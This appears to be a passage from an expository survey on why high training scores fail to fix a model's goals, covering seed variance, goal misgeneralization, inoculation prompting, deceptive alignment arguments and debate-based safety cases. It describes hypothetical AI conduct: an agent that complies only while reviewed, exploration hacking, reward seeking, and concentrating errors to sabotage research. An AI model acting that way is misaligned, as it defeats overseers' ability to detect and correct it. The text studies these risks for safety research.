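Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, measured this effect in image classifiers by varying the scale of the random starting weights. With plain SGD, a small step size and batches of 128, a ResNet-9 network fitted more than 99.5% of its training images at every scale, but its test accuracy ranged from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest. Training for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 left this gap almost unchanged, so stopping too early did not cause it. With Adam, the gap was 4.3 percentage points. With a well-tuned form of SGD with weight decay, the gap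 disappeared and accuracy rose to 94.2%.

In that experiment the runs agreed on good answers, unlike the two-weight model's runs. But the test images came from the same source as the training images, so the result does not show how the networks would respond to a different kind of image. The starting scales also differed by a factor of 25, a far larger change than an ordinary change of random seed makes.

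### Repeat runs with the same test score

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) gave an early demonstration with ordinary seeds and natural data in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They fine-tuned BERT, a language model, 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the small classifier on top of BERT. On new examples from the same source as the training data, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

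McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on sentence pairs for which a shortcut fails. The shortcut is to assume that the first sentence implies the second if it contains all the second's words. This usually gives the right answer in the training data, much as a proxy goal can earn nearly the same reward as the intended one. It gives the wrong answer for "the doctor visited the lawyer", which does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs like this, with subject and object swapped, the models' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% and averaged 19%, compared with 50% for guessing.

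The team attributed the spread to a loss surface with many equally attractive minima, where small chance differences in training determine which one the network reaches. They did not test this explanation directly. They also conjectured that the models would vary even more if BERT's pre-training were repeated.

In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) provide evidence for that conjecture. They pre-trained 25 copies of BERT with different seeds and fine-tuned each several times. On familiar examples of the sentence task, two models from the same pre-training run agreed 93.6% of the time, and two from different runs agreed 90.1%. On the examples designed to defeat shortcuts, the figures were 88.3% and 81.9%, so changing the pre-training run reduced agreement more on the unfamiliar examples.

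The fine-tuning seed can also affect safety. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small language models on harmless instruction data, with five seeds for each combination of model and dataset. They measured the share of 440 unsafe requests that each model fulfilled. In the most extreme case, a one-billion-parameter Llama model fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another, with otherwise identical training. Some of this gap may come from random sampling of responses, because scores also varied when the team tested a single model repeatedly.

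### Refusals in 150 language models

The largest study of this question for safety behaviour is *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, October 2026). The researchers tested whether a second pre-training run on the same data, followed by the same safety training, would produce a model that refuses the same requests. They started from 75 public one-billion-parameter models, which had been pre-trained on 25 datasets with three seeds per dataset. They then safety-trained two copies of each model on the same examples in different orders, which produced 150 models.

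Each model answered 3,212 adversarial prompts 20 times, and an automatic judge decided which responses were refusals. The team then measured the correlation between two models' refusal rates across prompts, correcting for the noise from having only 20 responses per prompt. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two models' refusal rates rise and fall together perfectly.

| What the two models share | Average correlation |
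|---|---|
| Pre-training run and data | 0.984 |
| Pre-training data only | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

Repeating the safety training hardly changed which prompts a model refused, but repeating the pre-training changed this considerably. Changing the data as well made only a little further difference. The three effects ranked in the same order for all 25 datasets. A model's refusal rates on 50 random prompts were enough to identify its pre-training run, out of 75 candidates, 98% of the time.

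The seed, which determines both the starting weights and the order of the data, seems to explain little of this. Chang and colleagues repeated one pre-training run twice with its original seed. The reruns differed from the original only in hardware and software, and from each other only in the small rounding differences that parallel processors introduce. The profiles from these three runs had an average correlation of 0.844, barely above the 0.814 for runs on the same data with different seeds. In two further runs, sharing only the starting weights or only the data order had no detectable effect.

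This complicates the lesson of the two-weight model, in which the starting point settled everything that the data left open. In these networks, tiny disturbances during training appear to matter almost as much as a new starting point. A theorem that predicted the final model from its starting weights would then be of little practical use, because nobody could track every rounding error. A theorem about the distribution of final models would be a more realistic aim. (Refusals may also shift within a run, since checkpoints of a single run can differ sharply on unusual prompts.)

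The data had a much stronger effect on how often models failed to refuse. The dataset accounted for 49% of the variance in the overall rate, the pre-training run for 32% and the safety-training seed for 19%. These shares are imprecise (the 95% interval for the dataset is 12% to 70%), but they fit the results of Fraser and colleagues: a new fine-tuning seed can noticeably shift a model's overall rate even if it hardly affects which prompts are difficult.

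The data has a strong effect, but a single model is still not a reliable guide to its dataset. When Chang and colleagues compared two datasets using one model from each, 23% of the comparisons reversed the ranking given by the average of all six models per dataset.

The study has two main weaknesses. Its largest models are tiny by current standards, although the pattern was similar at 150 million, 300 million and one billion parameters. The judge also missed many refusals. It put the average non-refusal rate at 53%, which a human audit lowered to 28%. Such errors could make closely related models look more alike than they are. When two of the researchers labelled 1,200 responses from four models without seeing the judge's decisions, the gap between related and unrelated runs was smaller but still present.

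### What repeated runs can establish

Much of a model's behaviour is nevertheless the same from run to run. In the study by McCoy and colleagues, all 100 models were right on 66% of the familiar examples and all were wrong on another 5%. On the unfamiliar examples, results were reasonably consistent in five of the six main categories. In the refusal study, the correlation of 0.811 indicates that the models had much behaviour in common. On the tenth of prompts that one model refused least often, the non-refusal rate of a model from another run on the same data was 93% of the first model's rate. In the experiments of Fraser and colleagues, fine-tuning made the models fulfil more unsafe requests in every case, though the size of the increase varied.

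Larger models may agree more across random seeds. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared the next-token probabilities of language models with different seeds throughout training. The models first became more alike, then diverged sharply. The larger models then slowly converged again, faster with increasing size, but the smaller ones never did. Agreement was strongest for frequent tokens and for function words such as "the", so it was weakest where training provides the fewest examples.

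Stability of this kind can support conclusions that no current theorem provides. If n independent runs all have some property, then with 95% confidence the share of all possible runs that have it is at least

0.05^(1/n)

This is 97% for 100 runs, 89% for 25 and 55% for five. The calculation assumes only that the runs are independent and that future runs follow the same procedure, so it needs no assumptions about smoothness, convexity or the tails of the noise.

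For example, none of the 100 BERT models scored above 4% on sentence pairs in which the shortcut misreads a passive construction. One can therefore be confident that at least 97% of further runs would also get almost all of these pairs wrong, scoring 4% or less.

Comparisons have to allow for a limited number of test questions as well as a limited number of runs. Sellam and colleagues developed the Multi-Bootstrap, which repeatedly draws random samples from both the runs and the questions to measure how much the result changes. Using five pairs of runs, they found that doubling the length of BERT's pre-training improved accuracy on the sentence task by 0.7 percentage points, a difference that chance was very unlikely to explain. They found no clear effect on two other tasks. The method can also show that a result is specific to one model and not a general effect of the training procedure.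 For example, two copies of BERT that differed only in their pre-training seed scored 0.37 and 0.57 on a measure of gender bias in resolving pronouns.

The main obstacle is the amount of compute required. Chang and colleagues cite a project that pre-trained ten models with seven billion parameters each, using about 15,000 GPU-hours per model, and the largest current models need far more. Developers can repeat only the fine-tuning with much less compute, but the refusal study suggests that this would miss most of the variation in which prompts a model refuses.

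Repeated runs also provide evidence only about the inputs tested. A thousand runs of the two-weight model would agree perfectly on every input with x₁ = x₂, and a tester would see them disagree only after trying an input where x₁ and x₂ differ, such as (1, −1).

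## Why the same training score fits different objectives

A training objective scores only what a model does in training, so two models that act alike there get the same score, even if they have different goals and would act differently elsewhere. Statisticians call this an identification problem, because data identify a quantity only if different values of it would produce different distributions of data. In the maze where every door is red, for example, even unlimited training results would not show whether the agent seeks doors or red things.

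### What scores cannot distinguish

*Norms at a Price* (Baum, Binkytė and Jahn, 2026) formalises the problem and illustrates it with an email agent that must never disclose the contents of private messages. An unconditional policy never discloses them. A conditional policy discloses nothing while someone reviews its traffic, but forwards a message to rescue a stalled negotiation once the review stops.

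An episode is one run of the agent, and its trajectory is the record of what happens in that run. Let ω = 1 for scored episodes, whose trajectories lead to a training update, an evaluation verdict or a decision about deployment, and ω = 0 for all others. The agent doesn't observe ω, but it may be able to estimate it from context. Baum et al. observe that if the training objective depends only on trajectories from scored episodes, then any two policies with the same distribution of trajectories in those episodes get the same score and the same training updates.

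The proof is a "definition chase". A conditional policy that always recognises scored episodes (ω = 1), and acts in them as the unconditional policy does, produces the same trajectories in those episodes. The objective depends only on those trajectories, so it has the same value for both policies, even though they differ in unscored episodes (ω = 0).

Any two functions that agree on the training distribution get the same score, but they do not necessarily get the same updates. Suppose a model with weights (a, b) outputs abx, the correct output is 2x, and the loss is ½(2 − ab)². The weights (1, 1) and (2, ½) give the same output on every input. With a step size of 0.1, one update takes the first pair to (1.1, 1.1) and the second to (2.05, 0.7), so the outputs become 1.21x and about 1.44x. The updates differ because they depend on the parameters as well as the outputs. They are guaranteed to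 match only in special cases, such as when both models already fit the data exactly and both gradients are zero. A penalty on large weights can also give two models with equal behaviour different total losses, because it depends on their weights.

The result also doesn't favour either policy. Baum and colleagues accept that where the data fit both, the outcome depends on inductive bias, including biases from the optimiser, the architecture and the pre-training. They conclude that behavioural evidence from training can't certify unconditional compliance, but this doesn't make conditional compliance likely.

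*Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (Baum, Binkytė and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, separates two properties that ω had combined: whether an episode is scored, and whether the scoring would register a violation. This gives three kinds of episode.

| Episode | Unconditional policy | Conditional policy | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored, and scoring would register a violation | forwards nothing | forwards nothing | none |
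| Scored, but scoring would miss a violation | forwards nothing, and the deal stalls | forwards a message and closes the deal | the conditional policy scores higher |
| Unscored | forwards nothing | forwards a message when it pays | none |

In the middle row, the policies no longer tie, and the wrong one scores higher. Suppose that in 1% of scored episodes, the only way to earn a task reward of 1 is to commit a violation that the scoring misses. The conditional policy then earns 0.01 more on average than the policy that always complies. A theorem that training converges to the highest expected reward would then be evidence against unconditional compliance.

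Baum and colleagues also argue that nobody can fill this gap in the data, because registering a violation turns the episode into one where scoring registers violations. That is true by definition, but a developer can still learn about unreviewed episodes by sampling. If the developer chooses at random, after each deployment episode, whether to review it, the agent can't know in advance which episodes will be reviewed, and the reviewed ones are a fair sample of the rest. If reviewers check 10,000 episodes and find no violation, then with 95% confidence at most 0.03% of episodes in that period contained a violation they would recognise. The argument still fully applies to violations they would not recognise. Baum and colleagues grant that random audits make it harder for an agent to predict when a violation will go undetected, but object that a large enough gain could still outweigh the risk.

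Perfect feedback doesn't remove the problem either. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI weather reporter that is asked, among other things, whether the sun was shining, which the developers did not measure. An honest agent gives its own best estimate. Another agent gives whatever answer the developers would judge to be true. If the developers' judgements are correct throughout training, both agents get full marks, and their answers differ only where the developers would be mistaken. The paper proves that no training strategy whose feedback depends only on the agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent. The proof assumes agents that still act optimally after any change in their environment, so lack of skill doesn't explain the failure. As with the email agent, the theorem rules out certainty but doesn't establish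 how likely training is to produce an honest agent.

### When a few training situations separate the goals

In the maze with red doors, the two goals lead to the same behaviour in every training situation. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when a few training situations make the goals lead to different behaviour. In its main example, a mouse searches mazes for cheese. The cheese is usually in the top left corner, so "go to the corner" is a proxy goal that nearly always leads to the same behaviour as "go to the cheese".

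Each maze layout is a level. The policy observes the whole level, and total reward lies between 0 and 1. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. It is C-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal earns a true-goal reward more than C below the maximum attainable. C-distinguishing levels make up a share α of training levels and a larger share β of deployment levels, and the rest are non-distinguishing.

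Their first theorem concerns ordinary training, which maximises expected reward over a fixed distribution of levels. It assumes only that the trained policy's expected reward is within ε of the maximum. If α ≤ ε, some policy that meets this condition is optimal for the proxy goal in deployment but falls short on the true goal by more than βC.

For example, suppose 1% of training levels and 90% of deployment levels separate the goals, and training is optimal to within 0.01. The proof uses a policy that always pursues the proxy and loses more than C = 0.8 of the true reward on every level that separates the goals. In training, this policy is optimal on 99% of levels and loses at most 1 on the rest, so its average shortfall is at most 0.01, which is within the training tolerance. In deployment, it loses more than 0.8 on 90% of levels, so its average shortfall is more than 0.72.

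The theorem shows that such a policy is admissible, but the paper does not model whether training would find it. The result also depends on the gap between approximate and exact optimality. A policy with exactly the maximum expected reward has to be optimal on every level that occurs in training, because it can see which level it is in and a loss on any of them would lower the average. It could then pursue the proxy at the expense of the true goal only on levels that training never includes. If training has no distinguishing levels, however, then α = 0 and the condition α ≤ ε holds even for ε = 0, so a policy can be exactly optimal in training and still pursue the proxy everywhere.

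Convergence rates are therefore relevant to the learned objective when training contains situations that separate the candidate objectives. In the example, suppose each distinguishing level is at most 90 times as common in deployment as in training. Because the shortfall on a level is never negative, the average shortfall in deployment is at most 90 times the average in training. Guaranteeing a deployment average below 0.05 requires training to within about 0.00056 of the maximum. If the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√t after t updates, reaching 0.00056 takes more than 300 times as many updates as reaching 0.01. The developer would also have to know the factor of 90 in advance.

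### Training on the worst levels

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose changing the objective instead. The regret of a policy on a level is the best attainable reward there minus the reward the policy gets. Minimax expected regret training tries to minimize the policy's worst-case regret by having an adversary choose the levels where the current policy's regret is highest. If the mouse ignores the cheese and runs to the corner, the adversary moves the cheese away from the corner.

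The second theorem guarantees that any policy within ε of the minimax optimum also comes within ε of the best attainable reward in deployment, whatever the distribution of levels. Since a policy can see the level, a single policy can act optimally on all of them, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of this minimum has a regret of at most ε on every level, and therefore on average over any mixture of levels. In the example with ε = 0.01, the shortfall in deployment is at most 0.01, whereas the first theorem allows more than 0.72.

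Most of the difficulty lies in meeting the theorem's assumptions:

- The policy sees which level it is in. If it can't, the bound also includes the regret that even the best policy cannot avoid.
- Deployment contains only levels that the adversary could have chosen, and developers can train on them.
- The reward correctly favours the true goal on distinguishing levels.
- The adversary finds the worst levels, or nearly so, and training gets within ε of the minimax optimum. The theorem takes this success as given.

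The conditional email agent shows why the third assumption matters. If a violation doesn't affect the reward, it causes no measured regret, so training doesn't push the adversary to find it.

Regret also works better here than reward. An adversary that minimises reward could keep choosing a maze that no policy can solve. Every policy then has a worst-case reward of zero, so good and bad policies score the same.

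The experiments used three kinds of grid maze. In the first, the cheese was usually in the corner. In the second, it was usually on a dish, and the proxy goal was to reach the dish. In the third, the mouse collected keys to open chests. Most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, while test levels had 10 keys and 3 chests, so an agent that valued keys for themselves would waste time collecting more than it needed. The share of training levels that distinguished the intended goal from the proxy ranged from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison.

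Agents trained on a fixed distribution pursued the proxy in the corner and key mazes unless at least about 10% of the levels distinguished the proxy from the intended goal. In the dish mazes, 1% was enough to prevent this. The agents that failed were still competent, since they earned a high proxy reward on the test levels. Training for substantially longer made only a slight difference in the dish mazes, so better convergence was not an easy remedy.

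The regret-based methods generally did better. One stores the levels with the highest estimated regret and replays them, and another, ACCEL, also makes random edits to those levels. In the corner mazes, every regret-based method generalised correctly when 1% of levels were distinguishing. ACCEL was robust in all three kinds of maze even when one level in 100,000 was distinguishing, but only if a graph algorithm calculated the best attainable reward exactly.

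Such an algorithm won't exist for most real tasks. In practice, regret can be estimated from the highest reward the agent has ever achieved on the level, but with that estimate ACCEL did worse than fixed-distribution training in the key mazes. The distinguishing levels there have few chests, so the agent rarely earns a high reward by chance, and the estimate can miss the regret on those levels. Replay also can't help if no distinguishing level ever comes up, though ACCEL could still prevent the failure if its edits could turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

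### What decides between tied goals

When several goals fit the training data, which one an agent learns can still follow a pattern. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach an object, such as a red cross, in a maze. Some agents trained on a single goal object, and others trained on one object and then another. In tests, each agent chose between two objects, which it had never had to do in training.

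The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, and for about 90% of new pairs the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. Shape usually mattered more than colour. Agents trained in two stages kept preferences from the first stage after the second, even for features that no longer earned any reward. If the two goal objects shared a feature, the agents came to prefer that feature more strongly and the new object's other feature less strongly. Reversing the order of the stages could change the final preferences considerably.

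These agents' goals therefore depended on their whole training history, which can't be inferred from the final reward function or a high score on it. Brown and Young also built a simple model that predicts the agents' preferences from that history with good accuracy. Their agents are tiny, and the candidate goals differ only in colour and shape, so it is unclear how much of this applies to language models.

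Developers can also influence the choice. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to short maths questions, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. The resulting model used both on unrelated questions too. They then repeated the training on the same answers, but with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before each question. When they tested this model without the instruction, it almost never answered in Spanish, though it still often used capitals. Training with an instruction about capitals instead suppressed the capitals rather than the Spanish.

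They also applied the method to emergent misalignment, the broader harmful behaviour that fine-tuning on narrow faults, such as insecure code, can cause. On three datasets, training with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced harmful answers in tests without that instruction, though the models still learned the narrow behaviour.

This is consistent with the result about equal scores, because the instruction is part of the input and so changes the training distribution. With the instruction, the data fit both "answer in Spanish" and "answer in Spanish when told to", and no training example shows what to do without it. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model learns the second because the instruction makes the Spanish unsurprising, which reduces the pressure for a general change in the model.

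A toy calculation shows how large such an effect could be. Suppose the log-odds of answering in Spanish are g without the instruction and g + p with it, and training starts from g = −5 and p = 10. The model then answers in Spanish 0.7% of the time without the instruction and 99.3% of the time with it. If every training answer is in Spanish, the upward push on g equals one minus the current probability of Spanish. This push is initially about 150 times smaller when the instruction is present. With a step size of 1 and no instruction in the data, the model answers in Spanish more than half the time after about six updates. With the instruction in the data, the model takes about 1.6 million updates to reach that level when prompted without it. In both runs g grows without bound, so both models eventually answer in Spanish with or without the instruction, and a theorem about the limit would not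 capture the difference between them.

Experiments give this explanation some support. A prompt that resembled an effective instruction but didn't mention the fault failed to prevent emergent misalignment. In another test, the instruction relied on an invented fact, and it worked only after the team had taught the model that fact. The explanation is still incomplete, because the prompt "You write insecure code" could bring out broad misalignment in the treated models, although it had not appeared in training and contains no instruction to misbehave more broadly.

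*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that inoculation prompting cut emergent misalignment from reward hacking by 75% to 90% in production RL training. The paper also lists the method's drawbacks. Inoculation prompting works poorly if no prompt can bring out the unwanted trait beforehand, and in RL the instruction can lead the model to explore unwanted strategies. It also makes the trait conditional instead of removing it, so prompts that share keywords with the instruction, or even negate it, can bring the trait back. In this respect an inoculated model resembles the conditional email agent, except that the developer chose the condition.

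Their alternative replaces the instruction with a small set of additional weights that produce the unwanted trait. These weights stay fixed during training, and the developer removes them afterwards. All three versions suppressed traits well when no prompt could bring those traits out. Compared with inoculation prompting, the simplest version also left far fewer prompts that could bring the unwanted trait back, but on average it kept less of the wanted trait. Across nine test settings, the three versions together offered better trade-offs than inoculation prompting on average, but with wide uncertainty.

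### Inferring the goal from success in training

A training score close to the maximum can rule out goals that would often lose the model reward in training, but not goals that rarely or never would. If a model's average reward is within 0.001 of the maximum, it can lose 0.1 or more in at most 1% of training situations. Some argue that such a model must be close to having the intended goal, because pursuing anything other than the reward would sometimes make it act suboptimally, and training would correct that. This argument holds only for goals that would often lose reward. Even then, developers need to know the maximum reward, and they often don't.

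The forum post *Does SGD Produce Deceptive Alignment?* describes three kinds of model that have different goals but could all reach zero training loss. It assumes that any sufficiently powerful model is an optimiser. The first kind has the training objective as its own final goal. The second has a goal that refers to the objective, such as doing whatever the developers want. The third has some other goal, knows that it is in training, and performs well so that it can pursue that goal later.

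Varied training eliminates crude proxies, as the maze experiments show. But a model that works out what the training process rewards, and does that for its own reasons, would cope with new training situations as well as a model that really tracks the reward. The post makes the same point about adversarial examples. It also applies to minimax regret, because that theorem guarantees good behaviour on every level in the specified space, not a particular goal. If deployment includes situations outside that space, and the model can recognise them, the guarantee no longer applies.

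The post also argues that the third kind of model is the most likely, because very many final goals would give a model a reason to score well in training and only a few match the training objective. This count is weak evidence, since SGD doesn't choose at random among the models that fit. In the two-weight example, almost all the perfect solutions have enormous weights, and SGD never reaches them when it starts from small weights. The post's better argument is that the pressure to correct a proxy fades as the proxy gets closer to the objective. If the two agree in 99% of cases, correcting the proxy further brings only about 1% of the original benefit.

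People who expect training to produce the intended goal often argue that pursuing it directly seems simpler than pursuing something else and pretending. Baum and colleagues point out that inductive bias could favour either outcome. A bias towards simple policies favours unconditional compliance, which needs no test for whether anyone is watching, while a bias towards reusing existing abilities favours conditional compliance, because pre-trained models are already sensitive to context.

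Even a pure preference for simpler policies doesn't determine which goal a trained model ends up with. Suppose each extra bit in a policy's description halves its weight, meaning its relative probability, and the intended goal takes 100 bits to specify, giving it a weight of 2^(−100). The rival policies each combine some other goal with m bits of machinery for working out what training rewards and acting on it. The weights of all possible goals add up to at most 1 under this rule, so the rivals have a combined weight of at most 2^(−m), and close to that if most goals would work in such a policy. Simplicity therefore favours the rivals if m is well below 100 and the intended goal if m is well above it. Nobody knows m or the length of the intended goal's description for a real network, or how closely SGD follows such a rule.

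Reward can shape a policy without becoming its goal, though both sides of this argument tend to assume that the model has a goal related to the reward. In REINFORCE, the reward only scales the updates, and the model need not receive it as input or represent it. Training also reinforces only the responses that the model samples. A model that never samples the responses that would earn some reward can therefore settle into a stable policy without them, and nothing in training will penalise this. A theorem that guarantees the optimum in the limit of infinite sampling would not apply to such a run.

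*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* compares three predictions about powerful AI systems: that they will pursue reward for its own sake, that reward will have trained a mixture of context-dependent habits into them, or that they will have an almost arbitrary long-term goal. Supporters of all three point out that a system with such motivations would behave in ways that RL reinforces. If each hypothesis predicts a high training score with near certainty, observing a high score leaves their relative odds almost unchanged. A later post, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, stresses that it still matters which hypothesis is true, because near-identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment. It adds that the behavioral selection model leaves out how a system's own reflection might change its motivations.

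Other kinds of evidence can make one objective more likely than another. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes a way to distinguish models that pursue the grader's approval from those that pursue the intended goal. The researchers fine-tuned models on synthetic documents to make them believe that the grader's preferences conflicted with those of users or developers, then measured whose preferences the models followed. Checkpoints from an RL run of OpenAI's o3, without safety training, often sided with the grader, and did so more as training progressed. The method also identified a version of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b that had been deliberately trained to reward hack. Its average shift towards the grader's preference was 86%, compared with 33% for the unmodified model.

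For the o3 run, these results favour reward-seeking over the view that reward never becomes anything like a goal. However, they show only which goal best explains the model's behaviour. A model could respond to beliefs about the grader out of trained habit, without representing reward as something to pursue. The researchers also tested only the preferences they set against each other, so they would not have detected a long-term goal that favoured neither side.

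## Assumptions under which guarantees reach further

A high training score doesn't determine what a model does in new situations or what it aims at, so a guarantee about either needs further assumptions. Three recent proposals give examples. The UK AI Security Institute combines a special training game with limits on where the model works. Researchers at Google DeepMind assume that a model chooses its actions using a causal picture of the world. A paper from October 2026 replaces the single training objective with many separate requirements.

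### Training by debate

The institute's proposal applies to systems whose work humans can no longer check reliably. Two AI systems debate the answer to a question, a human (or a model that imitates one) judges the debate, and RL rewards the winner. This favours honesty if a capable opponent can usually expose a false answer.

Examining every part of a complicated answer would take far too long. If each claim rests on two subclaims, there are about a million claims 20 levels down. A debate follows a single path through these claims. The debaters choose the points that matter most, and the judge rules only on the last one.

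Buhl and colleagues apply debate to an AI agent that does AI research in a datacentre with no outside connection. The agent works for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends out a research paper, after which the developers reset the datacentre. The danger they examine in detail is sabotage, for example through faked results. Their safety case rests on four claims:

1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game, in which neither debater could gain much by switching to any other policy.
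2. In every such equilibrium, the system gives wrong answers in at most a share ε′ of cases.
3. Continued training during deployment keeps the error rate below a limit ε, which is higher than ε′.
4. A system with an error rate of ε cannot cause an unacceptable outcome in this setting.

UK AISI calls this type of argument an asymptotic guarantee, meaning a proof that a process will meet some specification given enough resources, such as training time, network capacity and good human data. A convergence theorem for debate training would support only the first claim.

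Claim 2 depends on the rules of the debate. Suppose a false argument has 1,000 steps, one of them is wrong, and neither debater can tell which. An opponent who has to pick one step to attack will miss the error 99.9% of the time, so the false argument usually wins. Because of such "obfuscated arguments", UK AISI expects that existing forms of debate would not converge to approximate honesty. Buhl and colleagues hope that the problem is avoided by a newer version, in which one system proposes subclaims and the other assigns probabilities to them. It gives useful answers only if small changes in those probabilities don't change the conclusion.

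The judges also have to be good enough. Random mistakes should average out over training, but the system would learn to exploit systematic ones. Buhl and colleagues suggest measuring human judgement in subjects such as mathematics, where the right answers are available, and concede that the results may not carry over to other subjects.

### Why a flat training curve does not show an equilibrium

Buhl and colleagues divide claim 1 into three parts: an equilibrium exists that models with realistic computing power can play, training has reached a local equilibrium, and this local equilibrium is also approximately global. As evidence for the second part, they propose diminishing returns from further training and outputs that look roughly reasonable, but neither supports the third part.

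Suppose a debater could win 90% of its debates on some topic by raising a certain objection, but raises it only once in a billion debates and otherwise wins 30%. The objection has a 99.9% chance of never coming up in a million training debates. If it never comes up, training can't reinforce it, and the win rate levels off at 30%, just as it would if 30% were the best possible.

In some forms of debate, the curve contains even less information. If two copies of one model play a symmetric game, each side wins half the time on average, however well they play. The average win rate is therefore flat from the first update, and developers have to measure progress another way, such as by testing the model against older opponents.

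A model may rarely use a strategy by accident, or because it is avoiding the strategy so that training won't reinforce it. Researchers call this deliberate avoidance exploration hacking. The case therefore needs exploration guarantees, meaning evidence that the models aren't missing high rewards from strategies they haven't tried. In *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, Pfau wants a test that perturbs the weights of an apparently converged model and uses the model's response to show that it isn't exploration hacking, but says such results are still far off.

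Buhl and colleagues list several other ideas. Developers could draw many samples from a weaker model they trust and check whether the best samples reveal strategies the main model should have found. They could also freeze one debater and train its opponent further. If the frozen debater's reward hardly drops, this is some evidence that it was not holding back. But the opponent's extra training also relies on exploration, so it could miss the same strategies. Buhl and colleagues say they don't know how to get robust exploration guarantees and call this a major gap.

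A commenter on the forum version of the work by Buhl and colleagues argues that a general solution may be almost as hard as alignment. A model might know a password that humans could check but that no realistic amount of trial and error would find. A guarantee covering this case would have to ensure that the model reveals whatever it knows that humans can verify. The commenter also expects debaters to keep improving with more RL, so developers may never see their performance level off. Developers would then need another way to decide when the debaters play well enough.

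This objection is strongest against a guarantee that covers every possible secret. A developer may need less, for example evidence that a model uses the objections it already raises in other contexts. Such evidence would count against the model deliberately holding back, but a global equilibrium also requires that no strategy the model hasn't tried would do better.

### Low stakes and continued training

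Even an honest equilibrium in training would not guarantee honest answers in deployment, where the questions may differ. Buhl and colleagues therefore keep debating the system's answers and actions while it is in use, and retrain it every k steps. This can work only where mistakes can be tolerated until the next update.

Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment, named this condition in the 2021 post *low stakes alignment*. If the inputs change, a system may do badly for a while, but retraining on the new inputs eventually corrects it. The cost of this delay is small if no small group of decisions can do much damage. More formally, let ρ be the most that a single decision can cost and k the number of decisions before retraining takes effect. Stakes are low if ρk is small compared with the total value at stake. With a perfect training objective, the total loss compared with an aligned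 system over T decisions is then at most of order

ρk√T

This is a regret bound, which limits the accumulated shortfall. As T grows, the average shortfall per decision shrinks like ρk/√T. If the training objective still permits a share ε′ of errors, Buhl and colleagues add a term:

ρk√T + ρε′T

The average then tends to ρε′ instead of zero, and continued training cannot remove this floor, which is similar to the one that constant step sizes leave in SGD.

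Suppose ρ = 1, k = 100, ε′ = 10⁻⁴ and T is a million. If the unknown constant in the bound is 1, the first term is 100,000 and the second is 100, so almost all of the loss the bound allows comes from slow adaptation. If retraining takes effect only after 1,000 decisions, the first term reaches a million. The bound would then certify nothing, because the system could lose no more than a million even if it made every decision as badly as possible.

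A bound on the total also doesn't limit when the losses occur. With k = 100, a system could make 900,000 perfect decisions and then 100,000 of the worst possible ones without exceeding the bound. For neural networks, the √T rate is itself an assumption.

### A hundred errors in a million outputs

An error rate of ε = 10⁻⁴ means an average of 100 errors in a million outputs. How much harm they cause depends on which outputs are wrong.

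Suppose the million outputs are actions in 100 separate research projects, with 10,000 actions each, and sabotaging a project takes ten bad actions. If the errors occur independently, each project has one on average, and the chance that a given project has ten or more is about one in nine million. The chance that any of the 100 projects does is about one in 90,000. But if the system can choose where to make its 100 errors, it can put ten into each of ten projects and sabotage all ten with the same error rate.

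UK AISI points out that, for asymptotic guarantees in general, standard learning theory treats the remaining failures as random draws from the data, whereas in the worst case an advanced model controls them strategically. Buhl and colleagues plan for this worst case by assuming that every error is as harmful as the setting allows. They then try to show that successful sabotage needs more bad actions than the agent can take in one project.

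An average over a million outputs is not enough for that, because all 100 errors could fall in one project. The argument requires a limit on errors within each project. It also requires that errors not add up across projects. Resetting the datacentre is meant to keep projects separate, though Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that copies of one system might coordinate without communicating, because they reason alike.

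Before anyone uses a finished paper, several more debates examine it, and the developers reject it if any debate finds it false. If each debate independently missed 10% of false papers, all five debates in a set of five would miss only one in 100,000. Extra debates would not help if they all missed false papers because of the same blind spot.

If a single bad action can cause a disaster, the error rate must be much lower. Keeping the chance of any error in a million independent outputs below 1% requires an ε of about one in 100 million. To confirm that rate with 95% confidence by testing, evaluators would have to check about 300 million outputs and find no errors. Debate is intended for outputs that people struggle to check at all. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) studies a different approach, in which the agent asks a human mentor for guidance before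 it tries a dangerous action.

Correct answers can also cause harm. Pfau describes a model that always gives reasonable research advice but steers its users away from one promising direction, or gradually sets up weaknesses in their software. If many answers are equally good, a model can pursue a side objective by choosing among them and still have an error rate of zero.

A footnote in the forum version of the sketch is almost certainly missing the word "not" where it states that the argument "does guarantee robustness to distribution shifts or internalisation of certain values". The same footnote adds that strong exploration guarantees might make robustness guarantees possible, which suggests that the argument does not already provide them, and the main text relies on continued training because the system may behave differently in deployment.

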